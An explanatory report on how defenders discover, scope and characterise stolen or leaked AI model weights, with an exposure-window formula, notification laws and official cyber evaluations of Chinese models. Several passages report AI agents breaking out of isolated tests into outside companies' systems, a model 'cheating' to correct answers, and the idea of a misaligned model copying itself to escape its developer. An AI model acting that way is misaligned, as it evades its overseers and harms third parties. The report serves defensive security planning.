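# How quickly defenders can characterise and counter a stolen or leaked AI model

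## Stolen models and the time it takes to respond

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers using huge amounts of text and other data until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the weights and knows the model's architecture, the fixed arrangement of calculations that uses them, can run the model. Once an outsider obtains the weights against the owner's wishes, nobody can recall the copy. The defenders, who include the developer, governments, software makers and the organisations a thief might attack, can then only learn what the model can do and try to limit its use. The harm depends partly on how quickly they do both.

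Much of the public work on model weights concerns preventing their theft. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for a study of how to protect weights, and named planning for the aftermath of a theft as important but outside the study's scope. Prevention is still far from finished, though. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence for the second *International AI Safety Report*, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. They judge that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and that some of the remedies, such as securing hardware supply chains, would likely take years.

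### What a copy gives, and what the owner loses

A thief who has a model's weights needs only its architecture and the computing power to run it, according to RAND. The architecture is much smaller than the weights, harder to protect, and possibly readable from their structure. RAND put the cost of running a model in 2024 at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word, and a thousand tokens make about 750 words). Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. At RAND's price, one thousandth of the GPT-4 sum would have bought more than 15 billion tokens. A thief without a large company's economies of scale would probably pay more per token, but running a model still costs far less than training one. The files for the biggest models reached terabytes when RAND wrote, which makes a copy easier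 to notice in transit, but a few ordinary hard drives can store it.

In some cases, though not all, someone who steals a model's weights could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost, according to RAND researchers quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024). One exception is a thief with no machines big enough to run it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating the most advanced models, goes further and describes access to the weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself. This seems a little too strong, because someone who has trained a model also knows how to train the next one, and the weights reveal little of that knowledge.

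The owner loses control over how the model is used. Customers of a hosted model send their requests to the owner's servers, where the owner can watch accounts for suspicious patterns, filter requests and answers, fix a flaw for all users at once, and close an account or withdraw the model. The owner can do none of this with a copy running on someone else's servers. The copy is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, because the effects of that training are in the weights, but Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people disabled such safeguards by retraining the model on harmful examples.

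The same authors expect stolen weights to pose risks like those of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, but potentially without any of the mitigations. A developer who intends to publish can first remove dangerous material from the training data and test what the model can do after hostile retraining, as OpenAI did before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. The developer of a closed model has less reason to do either, because it relies on its own servers to control public access to the model.

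### Five situations that look alike

People use the word "stealing" loosely about AI models. What matters for the response is what the outsider ends up holding.

| Situation | What the outsider holds | When the owner is likely to know | What the owner can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret theft | A full copy of the weights | Late, or never | Nothing to the copy |
| Public leak | A full copy, open to anyone who finds it | Soon after it appears online | Ask websites to take it down; private copies survive |
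| Open-weight release | A full copy, with the developer's consent | Beforehand | Prepare in advance; publish fixes that users may ignore |
| Distillation | A different model, trained on the original's outputs | When the pattern of requests stands out | Block the accounts; the copied abilities stay copied |
| Unauthorised access | A password or key to the hosted model | When the usage or the bill looks wrong | Revoke the access |

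A model is stolen when someone copies its weights without the owner's consent, and leaked when that copy becomes public. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is not theft in this sense, although American officials have called it stealing. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls*, the Treasury Secretary and the White House's science adviser both used such language in July 2026 about Chinese companies that had trained on the outputs of Claude and ChatGPT. A company that distills a model still has to build and train its own, and may get only some of the original's abilities. Transformer adds that outsiders do not know how much of the strength of Kimi, the Chinese model at issue, came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity.

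Unauthorised access is by far the most common of the five in the recent news. A company can end it by cancelling the stolen keys, a remedy that does not work against a stolen copy of the model. Until the keys are cancelled, criminals can use them to run up large bills on a hosted model. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers and its incident-response firm Mandiant found charges of up to $1 million before the attackers lost access. One service that resells stolen access announced several outages to its customers, probably because victims had found the break-ins and cancelled the keys.

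Anthropic had restricted its model Claude Mythos to selected companies and non-profits because of its skill at exploiting software flaws, but a worker at a contractor gained access and shared it with colleagues. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group asked the model only for simple jobs, such as building websites, to avoid being noticed and shut out by Anthropic. People with the weights on their own machines would have had no reason for such caution.

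The categories can overlap in a single incident. In October 2026 attackers broke into a service where users of the coding tool OpenCode keep their keys to AI models. According to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026), users saw unauthorised charges, in at least one case more than $1,000, and OpenCode described the incident as a large-scale distillation attack. If that description is right, cancelling the keys stopped the charges and kept the attackers from collecting more outputs, but could not retrieve the outputs they already had.

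### The public record

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. A year and a half earlier, RAND had written that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The two statements are compatible because Bengio and colleagues treat theft and leakage as separate ways closed weights get out, and their statement is only about theft.

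One case since then, at Fireworks AI, comes close. The American company, which runs AI models for other businesses, noticed on 6 October 2026 that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. It began notifying customers the next day, and at first reported no sign of access to their models or datasets. On 24 October intruders got in again, through a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. The company then reported "impact to secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of customer accounts, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. The Russian business outlet Инк dates the company's statement to 9 November and lists model weights among the compromised data. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) also describes unauthorised access to incomplete weights.

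This is not a confirmed theft of a frontier model, meaning one at or near the best of its time. Access to the files does not prove that anyone copied them, and none of the three accounts mentions a frontier developer's weights. The accounts also don't explain what "incomplete" means, which could be half-trained models or only part of the files. Fireworks mainly gives developers access to open models, so the files may well have been customers' adaptations of weights that anyone can download.

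In another incident that autumn, OpenAI found a hidden recording device in a San Francisco conference room on 30 September, and the FBI later arrested one of the company's engineers. As far as is publicly known, no weights were involved. OpenAI's statement of 13 October, reproduced in Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026), said the company had "no indications" that he had taken weights, source code or customer data. The charge, illegal recording, is still only an allegation.

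Almost no model thefts are on record. This is weak evidence that they do not happen, since a thief has little to gain by announcing one and the victim may not know. With so few recorded cases, most of the timings relevant to stolen models come instead from open-weight releases, leaks, ordinary intrusions and stolen hacking tools.

### Who would steal weights, and why

Bengio and colleagues say the possible thieves range from amateur hackers to nation-states. The companies seem most worried about rivals, governments and their own staff. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, OpenAI has warned employees in training sessions that outsiders may offer them money, eavesdrop on them in cafés or try to seduce them, and employees at Anthropic and Google have had similar warnings.

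*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that Banerjee admits to writing in a hurry, argues that several motives for theft are weak. A thief who sold public access to the model could not match the original developer's prices. A thief who hoped to learn how to build such models would learn little beyond the architecture, unless the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents. Another government might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but Banerjee doubts that they are worth that much while open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a couple of months. Bengio and colleagues put that lag at somewhat under a year, which would make a sale more plausible.

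The stronger motives on Banerjee's list are to misuse a model with its safeguards removed, for instance for mass surveillance or weapons development, and to get a model before its developer releases it. If an unreleased model speeds up AI research, a country that is behind could use it to catch up. Stealing it would also shorten the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. Banerjee also mentions activists who might publish the weights on principle, and a misaligned model that copies itself elsewhere to escape its developer's control.

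The thief's motive affects how soon anyone discovers the theft. Activists who publish a model reveal the theft by doing so. A government that wants the model for its own laboratories has strong reason to keep the theft secret, and Banerjee thinks the diplomatic consequences of being caught would usually deter a state from publishing stolen weights.

### The exposure window

Five intervals, all in days, are enough for a rough account of the contest between a thief and the defenders.

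- **D, discovery:** from the copying of the weights to the day the defenders learn of it.
- **C, characterisation:** the time it takes to find out what the model can do, how reliably and at what cost.
- **B, building:** the time it takes to prepare countermeasures, such as a software patch or a rule that detects a certain kind of attack.
- **R, roll-out:** the time until those countermeasures are in place on the systems that need them.
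- **A, the thief's set-up time:** from the copying of the weights to the day the thief can put the model to its intended use.

Both sides' clocks start when the copy is made. If the defenders take their steps one after another, they finish on day D + C + B + R, while the thief is ready on day A. The exposure window is the time in between:

exposure window = max(0, D + C + B + R − A)

The "max" is there because the defenders may finish first, in which case the window is zero and not some negative number of days.

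Suppose, with invented figures, that discovery takes 30 days, characterisation 7, building 14 and roll-out 60, and that the thief needs 10 days to set up. The defenders finish on day 111, which leaves the thief a window of 101 days. Characterising the model instantly would shorten that window by only 7 days, to 94, whereas halving the roll-out time would shorten it by 30, to 71.

Defenders can start on countermeasures while they are still measuring what the model can do. If C and B overlap completely, only the longer of the two counts, instead of their sum. In the example this again gives 94 days, so testing at ordinary speed during the building work saves as much time as instant testing beforehand. However, defenders who build before they know what the model can do may build the wrong countermeasures.

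Measurement still matters, because the window would grow to 154 days if C were 60 days instead of 7. Good measurements can also shorten the other terms, for example by showing which systems to patch first. But the arithmetic shows that fast measurement cannot make up for late discovery or a slow roll-out.

The Fireworks case gives a rough check on the figure of 30 days for discovery, but not on the 10 days for set-up. The company's statement of 9 November came 34 days after the first detected intrusion and 16 days after the second. It is unclear which intrusion exposed the models, and the company may have known they were affected some days before it said so. Fireworks noticed each break-in quickly but took weeks to report publicly that models were among the things affected. Discovery in the sense of D requires more than noticing an intruder.

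Stolen keys offer a comparison for how long a thief might take to set up a stolen model. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes two cases that the security firm Wiz traced in autumn 2026. In both, someone tested the key within 30 minutes of getting it, but mass use began only on the fourth day in one case and after seven days in the other. A thief with a key needs no hardware, whereas a thief with weights has to find machines that can hold the model, get it running and probably train away its refusals. A government with a data centre ready might do that in less than 10 days, and a small criminal group might need far longer.

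The formula makes important simplifications. It assumes that roll-out finishes on a single day, although protection actually arrives system by system, and it counts all days equally, however much damage a thief does in each. Some misuses may have no adequate countermeasure, in which case the exposure window never closes. The formula also applies to deliberate open-weight releases, where the developer knows the date in advance and D can be negative. With the invented figures above, and 10 days for a malicious user to set up, there would be no exposure window if the developer and the other defenders began work 71 days before publication.

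## Finding out what was taken and whom to tell

A developer that suspects a theft has to work out which version of the model the thief copied, what else the thief took, when the theft happened and who has the copy now. Security teams call this scoping. The answers determine most of the terms in the exposure-window formula, and a wrong answer can waste months of defensive work.

### Four questions for the owner

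Developers save a model many times during training, and each saved version is a checkpoint. A large company may hold several checkpoints of what its customers think of as one model: the raw version from before safety training, the version on sale, and newer versions that only its staff have used. If the thief copied the version on sale, defenders already know a lot about it, because the developer tested it before release and the public has used it since. Characterisation (C in the formula) might then take almost no time. An internal version may have few or no test results, and it may be more capable than any model the defenders have. If the stolen checkpoint is from before safety training, the thief doesn't have to remove refusals.

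The owner must also check whether the thief got the whole model. Developers split the largest models across many files, and a partial set may be useless, but a complete set saved halfway through training might work quite well.

Anything the thief took besides the weights changes the estimate of A, the thief's set-up time. The inference code, the software that runs the model, contains the architecture, so the thief doesn't have to reconstruct it. Tools that let the model run commands or search the web help the thief get closer to the performance the developer measured. Training data and training code help the thief build the next model, and software patches can do little about that.

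The date the files were copied sets day 0 for both sides. It also narrows down which checkpoint was taken, since a thief who copied files in March cannot have a model that finished training in May. If the owner cannot establish that date, the cautious assumption is the earliest one the evidence allows.

The thief's identity affects how long it takes to set up the model and how likely it is to be published. Attribution is often slow, though, and the intruder may not be the final holder. Criminals who break into networks commonly pass their access to a second group. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual report on intrusions, puts the median time for that hand-off at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022 (Kutscher, 2026). Those groups trade access to networks, not model files, but the owner of stolen weights cannot assume that only one party holds them. Until the owner knows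 who has the weights, it has to plan for the plausible holder who could use them soonest.

### Why discovery may take longest

There are no confirmed thefts of frontier weights, so the closest evidence on discovery comes from ordinary intrusions. Mandiant measures dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's arrival and the first detection. Kutscher gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before, and 122 days for espionage. Intruders who install BRICKSTORM, a hidden-access program, on network equipment have gone unnoticed for nearly 400 days. Mandiant (2026) links the rise in the overall median to intruders of this kind, who stay on network-edge devices that usually lack monitoring.

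These figures make a large difference to the invented example in the previous section, where discovery took 30 days and the exposure window was 101 days. If discovery takes 14 days, the window shrinks to 85 days. If it takes 122 days, the window grows to 193 days, and if it takes 400, to 471. At the espionage median, discovery takes longer than the 81 days for characterisation, building and roll-out combined.

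These figures may not carry over well to an AI laboratory. They cover only intrusions that someone eventually found, so they leave out the most successful spies. The overall median also includes ransom gangs, who announce themselves because they want to be paid. According to Kutscher, victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, and in the rest the first sign presumably came from outside. A government that runs a stolen model in its own data centre gives outsiders very little to notice. Some espionage involves no network intrusion, as with the recording device at OpenAI.

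Dwell time also differs from D because it starts when the intruder gets in, while D starts when the weights are copied. If a spy searches a network for 115 days, copies the weights and is caught a week later, dwell time is 122 days but D is 7. Dwell time can also understate D if the company notices the intruder well before it learns what the intruder reached, as may have happened at Fireworks AI.

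An AI laboratory may well notice more than the average company, since it knows what thieves would want and terabytes of data are hard to move unnoticed. An incident at Anthropic mildly supports this. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral used AI agents to get into some of the company's business systems in under 12 hours. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic said the agents had not reached source code or weights. But Cathedral had a strong reason to come forward, because it was taking part in a programme that pays researchers for finding flaws, and Anthropic still accused it of not disclosing everything it had done. A thief would have disclosed nothing, and Anthropic would have had to work out the extent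 of the intrusion from its own records.

Those records may contain the evidence long before anyone looks for it. In July 2026 Anthropic found that its models had broken out of supposedly isolated tests and into the systems of three outside organisations. No weights were involved. Anthropic started looking because OpenAI had disclosed similar break-ins by its own models, not because an alarm had gone off. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began to review its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

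Investigators may also lack records from the start of an intrusion, because many companies keep network logs for only 90 days. If an intruder has been present for 122 days, the logs don't cover the first 32, and if the intruder has been present for 400 days, they don't cover the first 310. Kutscher warns that organisations in this position cannot tell how the intruder got in or how far the intrusion went. If model weights were stolen, the copying might have happened during the missing days.

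### A weights file without documentation

A thief who takes only the weights, without code or notes, still gets a file of tensors, which are rectangular blocks of numbers, each with a size and usually a name. According to the online discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, the sizes and names alone reveal a good deal about the model, and some file formats also store details of its architecture.

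A thief could work out the outline of the model from the sizes of the tensors in the file and how often they repeat. To use invented but realistic figures, if one tensor has 128,000 rows and 8,192 columns, the rows are probably the model's vocabulary of tokens, and 8,192 is the model's width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. If a group of similar tensors repeats 80 times, the model probably has 80 layers.

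Other details can't be worked out from the tensor sizes. A layer of width 8,192 might divide its work among 64 parallel units of 128 numbers or 128 units of 64, and the tensors could look identical either way. The sizes also don't reveal the activation function, a simple formula that the model applies to numbers inside each layer, but a thief could try the standard ones and keep whichever gives the best test results. The table that links each vocabulary row to a piece of text is often in a separate file, and a thief without it would have to work out what the model's outputs mean. The owner should therefore look for this small file in the logs too.

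One contributor to the discussion guessed that all this could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties the architecture contains. The same contributor recalled that getting Google's open model Gemma to work properly took real effort, even with a published description and a working but faulty version. These are informal guesses, and nobody in the discussion had tried it on a frontier model. If the work took 20 person-months and the thief had ten people doing it, it would take about 60 days and cut the window in the example from 101 days to 41.

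The same contributor called that scenario unrealistic, because people who can steal the weights can very likely steal some of the code as well. Unless the logs clearly show that the code was not taken, an owner should assume there will be no extra delay.

### The Mythos case: access that the owner could revoke

Claude Mythos Preview is the restricted model that a contractor's worker opened to colleagues. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg reported the unauthorised use two weeks later. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote that the group had used the model continuously since its release and still had access.

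The group had the worker's legitimate access to some of Anthropic's services, but it also had to guess where the model was located online. Tom's Hardware explains that it did this using the naming formats of Anthropic's earlier models. Those formats had leaked in a hack of Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. An investigator scoping the Mercor breach could easily have dismissed them as harmless.

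The day after Bloomberg's story, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating "a report of unauthorized access", wording that suggests it may have learned of the problem from journalists. A spokesperson told CBS News that the company had detected no breach outside the contractor's environment and no compromise of its own systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from the California Cybersecurity Integration Center for the state's public bodies, reports that three people were involved and that by 28 April Anthropic had revoked the access and reported no other concerns about access.

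The outsiders therefore had about two weeks of use before the story broke, and Anthropic shut them out within another week at most. As far as is publicly known, they never had the weights. If they had copied the weights, the first two weeks would have gone much the same way, but Anthropic could not have ended their use by revoking access. It would have spent the third week working out what the three of them could do with an unrestricted Mythos.

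### Whom the owner must tell, and how soon

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) agree to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to the law firm BCLP, they have two days to report when a model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A theft of frontier weights counts as a serious cybersecurity breach even if no one has yet been harmed. That reading is open to some dispute because, as another law firm, Latham & Watkins, complains, the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear.

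California's law, SB 53, is binding but has a much narrower trigger. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their removal, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Large developers then have 15 days from discovery to report it, or less if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Goodwin, 2025).

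Under that wording, a theft that has hurt nobody is not a critical safety incident. The duty to report would arise after the first injury, late in the exposure window and possibly months after the developer learned of the theft. A developer could voluntarily report earlier through a channel that the state lists in its Mythos bulletin. But the bulletin cites press reports for its account of the unauthorised access, and Anthropic for the assurance that the access had ended.

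New York was still considering a law when California passed SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it set no deadline for any of the incidents described here.

In the United States as a whole, whether the government is notified seems to depend largely on the companies. In April 2026 a group of senators wrote to the heads of nine AI companies to ask, among other things, whether they had policies for notifying the government of security threats (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The senators would hardly have needed to ask if a clear federal duty existed. Companies sometimes volunteer the information. For example, Anthropic told federal officials about the Cathedral intrusion, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*.

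Whether a law allows five days or 15 for the report matters little when discovery takes 122 days. What triggers the duty to report matters more, as does what happens after the report is made. The European and Californian reports both go to a government office. The software makers and network operators who would have to build and install countermeasures learn of the theft only if that office or the developer decides to tell them.

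### How ready the US government is

*AI Emergency Preparedness*, from July 2024, is the fullest public assessment of American readiness. It describes a scenario in which a foreign power steals a highly capable model, probably with an insider's help, while the developer has paused work so that it can improve the safeguards. The paper examines whether the government would learn of such an emergency, whether the right officials would be told, and whether they could act on the information.

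It finds weaknesses at each stage. Companies had to send the government the results of safety tests, but a company that noticed a dangerous ability during ordinary development did not have to report it. An official who received a warning might not know whom to pass it to, and a senior official might not understand why it was urgent. Few plans existed for acting on a warning. The paper says little about what to do once a thief has the weights. It lists steps for the first 48 hours after a model escapes its developer's control, but its section on stolen weights moves from detection to prevention without listing any such steps. Its only suggestion for after a theft is international coordination among everyone who holds a copy.

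Progress since then has been patchy. The reporting duties that the paper called a useful first step came from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California has partly filled the gap. It requires incident reports, though not for thefts that have caused no harm so far, and it protects whistleblowers, which the paper had also recommended. The paper had proposed that the US AI Safety Institute or the national cybersecurity agency regularly interview developers' staff. The institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still had no permanent leader in August 2026, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026).

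Two of the paper's other proposals would be cheap and would save time directly: written plans that name the people to call at AI companies and at the firms that rent out computing power, and regular drills to test those plans. Agencies may have done some of this in secret, but outsiders cannot easily tell, including a developer's security team that needs to know whom to call during a theft.

### Signs that the scoping has gone wrong

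An investigation's first count of incidents can be too low. Anthropic's review of its test transcripts initially found three incidents. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company disclosed a fourth in September, about seven weeks after the review began. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts to identify the four, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* (Stan, 2026), and the same outside partner had built all four tests. Once investigators find a shared origin like this, they can check everything else from the same source.

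News from outsiders is another bad sign. OpenAI gave its first account of its models' break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, on 21 July 2026. Eight days later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms* that the same episode had also compromised an account at the cloud company Modal Labs. Modal's chief technology officer confirmed this.

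Investigators should also be suspicious when the first trace of an intruder appears near the start of the surviving logs, because the intruder was probably there earlier. A statement that there is "no evidence" of access to the weights is only as reliable as the monitoring around them. Kutscher notes that on the network devices where BRICKSTORM hides, investigators often find few traces from which to work out the extent of the damage.

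Misidentifying the stolen checkpoint may be the most damaging error, and it is easy to make because the released version is the best known. Suppose, using the same invented figures as before, that the defenders learn of the theft on day 30 and assume the thief has the released model. They skip characterisation, rely on the published test results and finish building their countermeasures on day 44. On day 80, partway through the roll-out, someone works out that the thief has a stronger internal version and that the countermeasures don't work against it. The defenders start again with 7 days of testing, 14 of building and 60 of roll-out, and finish on day 161. The exposure window is 151 days, whereas a week of testing at the start would have kept it to 101.

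## Measuring what the model can do

The week of testing in that example is about the fastest that governments have managed so far. Twice in 2026, official testers published an assessment of a new Chinese model roughly seven days after its release. How much anyone can learn in a week depends on where they start.

The owner of a stolen model has a large head start in measuring what the model can do. It has the same weights as the thief, computers already set up to run them and usually earlier test results. It can switch off its own filters, and it may have kept a version from before safety training. Most of its work is filling gaps in what it already knows. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) studies a similar case, in which a company repeatedly tests one AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools) and can reuse old results as the agent changes.

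An outside body, such as a government testing institute, may have no prior experience with the model. It can download the weights if they have leaked publicly, but if they were stolen secretly, it needs the owner's help, and the owner may be reluctant to share another copy so soon after a theft.

The timings below all come from outside bodies and from models that developers released on purpose.

### From a file of weights to a first result

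Testers first have to get the model running, which is hard for the largest models. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), according to *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 20 of them. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve that number but might change how well the model works.

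A wrong setting can make a strong model look weak, so testers also check their installation. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) assessed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented H200 and B200 chips, it used DeepSeek's recommended settings, then confirmed that it could reproduce DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. If a stolen model has never been released, only its owner has a score to compare with, so outsiders working without the owner could mistake a bad installation for a weak model.

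Testers then have to remove the model's refusals, because they can't tell whether it could have done a task that it declined. With recent Chinese models this step has taken almost no time. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, refused none of the 13 attack scenarios that the security firm Irregular gave it. A stolen American model might refuse more often, because its refusal training comes with the weights.

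Testers should choose the tests before anyone sees a result. Most tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Short questions take little time, but long tasks limit how quickly testing can finish. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a cyber range with fairly strong defences. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for the older GPT-6 Astra. Testers with enough chips can start ten runs at once, but extra chips of the same kind do little to shorten any single run.

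Finally, the testers combine the scores and compare the model with others they already know. This comparison may be more useful to defenders than any single score. If the stolen model performs like one that has been on the market for eight months, defenders already have eight months of experience with attackers who had a similar model.

### How long official assessments have taken

CAISI assessed the first three models below by itself and Kimi K3 together with AISI.

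| Model | Released | Assessment published | Days | Notable gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Late August 2025 | End of September 2025 | About 40 | No attack on a whole simulated network |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 | No attack on a whole simulated network |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 7 | No attack on a whole simulated network; cyber score partly estimated |
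| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 | Nothing but cyber, and only some of the usual cyber tests |

CAISI doesn't give a release date for V4 Pro, so the table uses the date usually given. CAISI says it ran the evaluation in April.

The drop from more than five weeks to one probably overstates the improvement. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November, but the published assessment includes download figures from a month after the model's release, so it could not have appeared before early December. Both periods also run until publication, but officials can brief colleagues or software makers earlier, and presumably would during a theft.

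The Kimi K3 assessment came out four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released them. Before the release, Moonshot could still have cancelled it or added safeguards, an opportunity the owner of a stolen model doesn't have.

*Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes that the US Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of any major release. How much this would help depends on what the other defenders do in the meantime. In the invented example at the start of this report, if the 14 days of building start at the same time as testing, cutting testing from 36 days to 7 shortens the exposure window from 116 days to 94. A further cut to 3 days saves no time, because building takes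 14 days anyway, unless the earlier results stop the builders from working on the wrong thing.

### The test of Kimi K3

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the best public example of what evaluators can produce in a week. The two agencies tested the model on two kinds of task.

ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn a flaw it has been told about into an exploit, meaning a working attack. Its 41 tasks use recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the faulty code, through reading and writing memory that should be off limits, to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at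 cyber tasks, scored 24%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. Those models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any.

The other test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and the agencies estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. With a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models had finished it in six and seven of ten.

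From that one success the agencies conclude that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, if someone directs it to and gives it a way into the network. This seems fair if the claim is limited to weakly defended systems, because the range has no defenders, the model is not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a path for the attacker. The model's safeguards did not stop any of its attempts.

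The agencies ran only a selection of their cyber tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and they don't elaborate. The weights weren't public yet, so the testers presumably had to use the model on somebody else's servers. They may have worried that sending secret test tasks to those servers would expose the tasks.

AISI said it intended to run its usual, broader set of tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were out. By late October, three months later, AISI's blog listed no such result. By late November Moonshot had a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware). A preliminary assessment can easily remain the only one defenders have during the months when they need it.

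### Putting different tests on one scale

Testers often cannot give every model the same tasks, as happened with Kimi K3. CAISI deals with this using a method based on item response theory, which comes from the statistics of school exams. The models are the students and the tasks are the exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, each task has a difficulty, δ, and

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

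When a task's difficulty equals a model's ability, the model has a 50% chance of success. Software estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the observed successes and failures together. A model that attempted only hard tasks therefore isn't rated as weak merely because it failed many of them.

CAISI reports models' abilities in points, like chess ratings. In its Kimi K3 assessment, a difference of 400 points changes the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a factor of ten. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points weaker has odds of 1 to 10, or one success in 11 attempts (about 9%). If the stronger model solves an easier task 99% of the time, the weaker one still solves it 91% of the time. The Decoder describes the 400 points as a tenfold jump in probability, which can't be right, because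 a 50% chance would become 500%.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance. GPT-5.4 mini, a much smaller model, scored 749. The margins of error were 28 points for V4 Pro and 46 for GPT-5.4 mini, so their scores are hard to tell apart.

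CAISI's version of the formula assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in how sharply safety-test tasks separate models, so it gives each task a second number to measure this.

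A single ability score also hides what a model is unusually good or bad at. V4 Pro answered 90% of the GPQA-Diamond questions correctly but scored 32% on CAISI's main cyber benchmark. People deciding which networks to protect need the cyber score, and an average over science, mathematics and programming could mislead them. Kimi K3's overall cyber score, however, was based on ExploitBench alone, so the agencies gave it a wider margin of error than the other models' scores.

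### What 41 tasks and ten attempts can establish

Zero successes in 41 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. If the true rate is p, the chance of 41 failures in a row is (1 − p)^41. When p is 7%, that chance is about 5%, the usual cut-off for dismissing a possibility. To lower the limit to 1%, the testers would need about 300 failures in a row.

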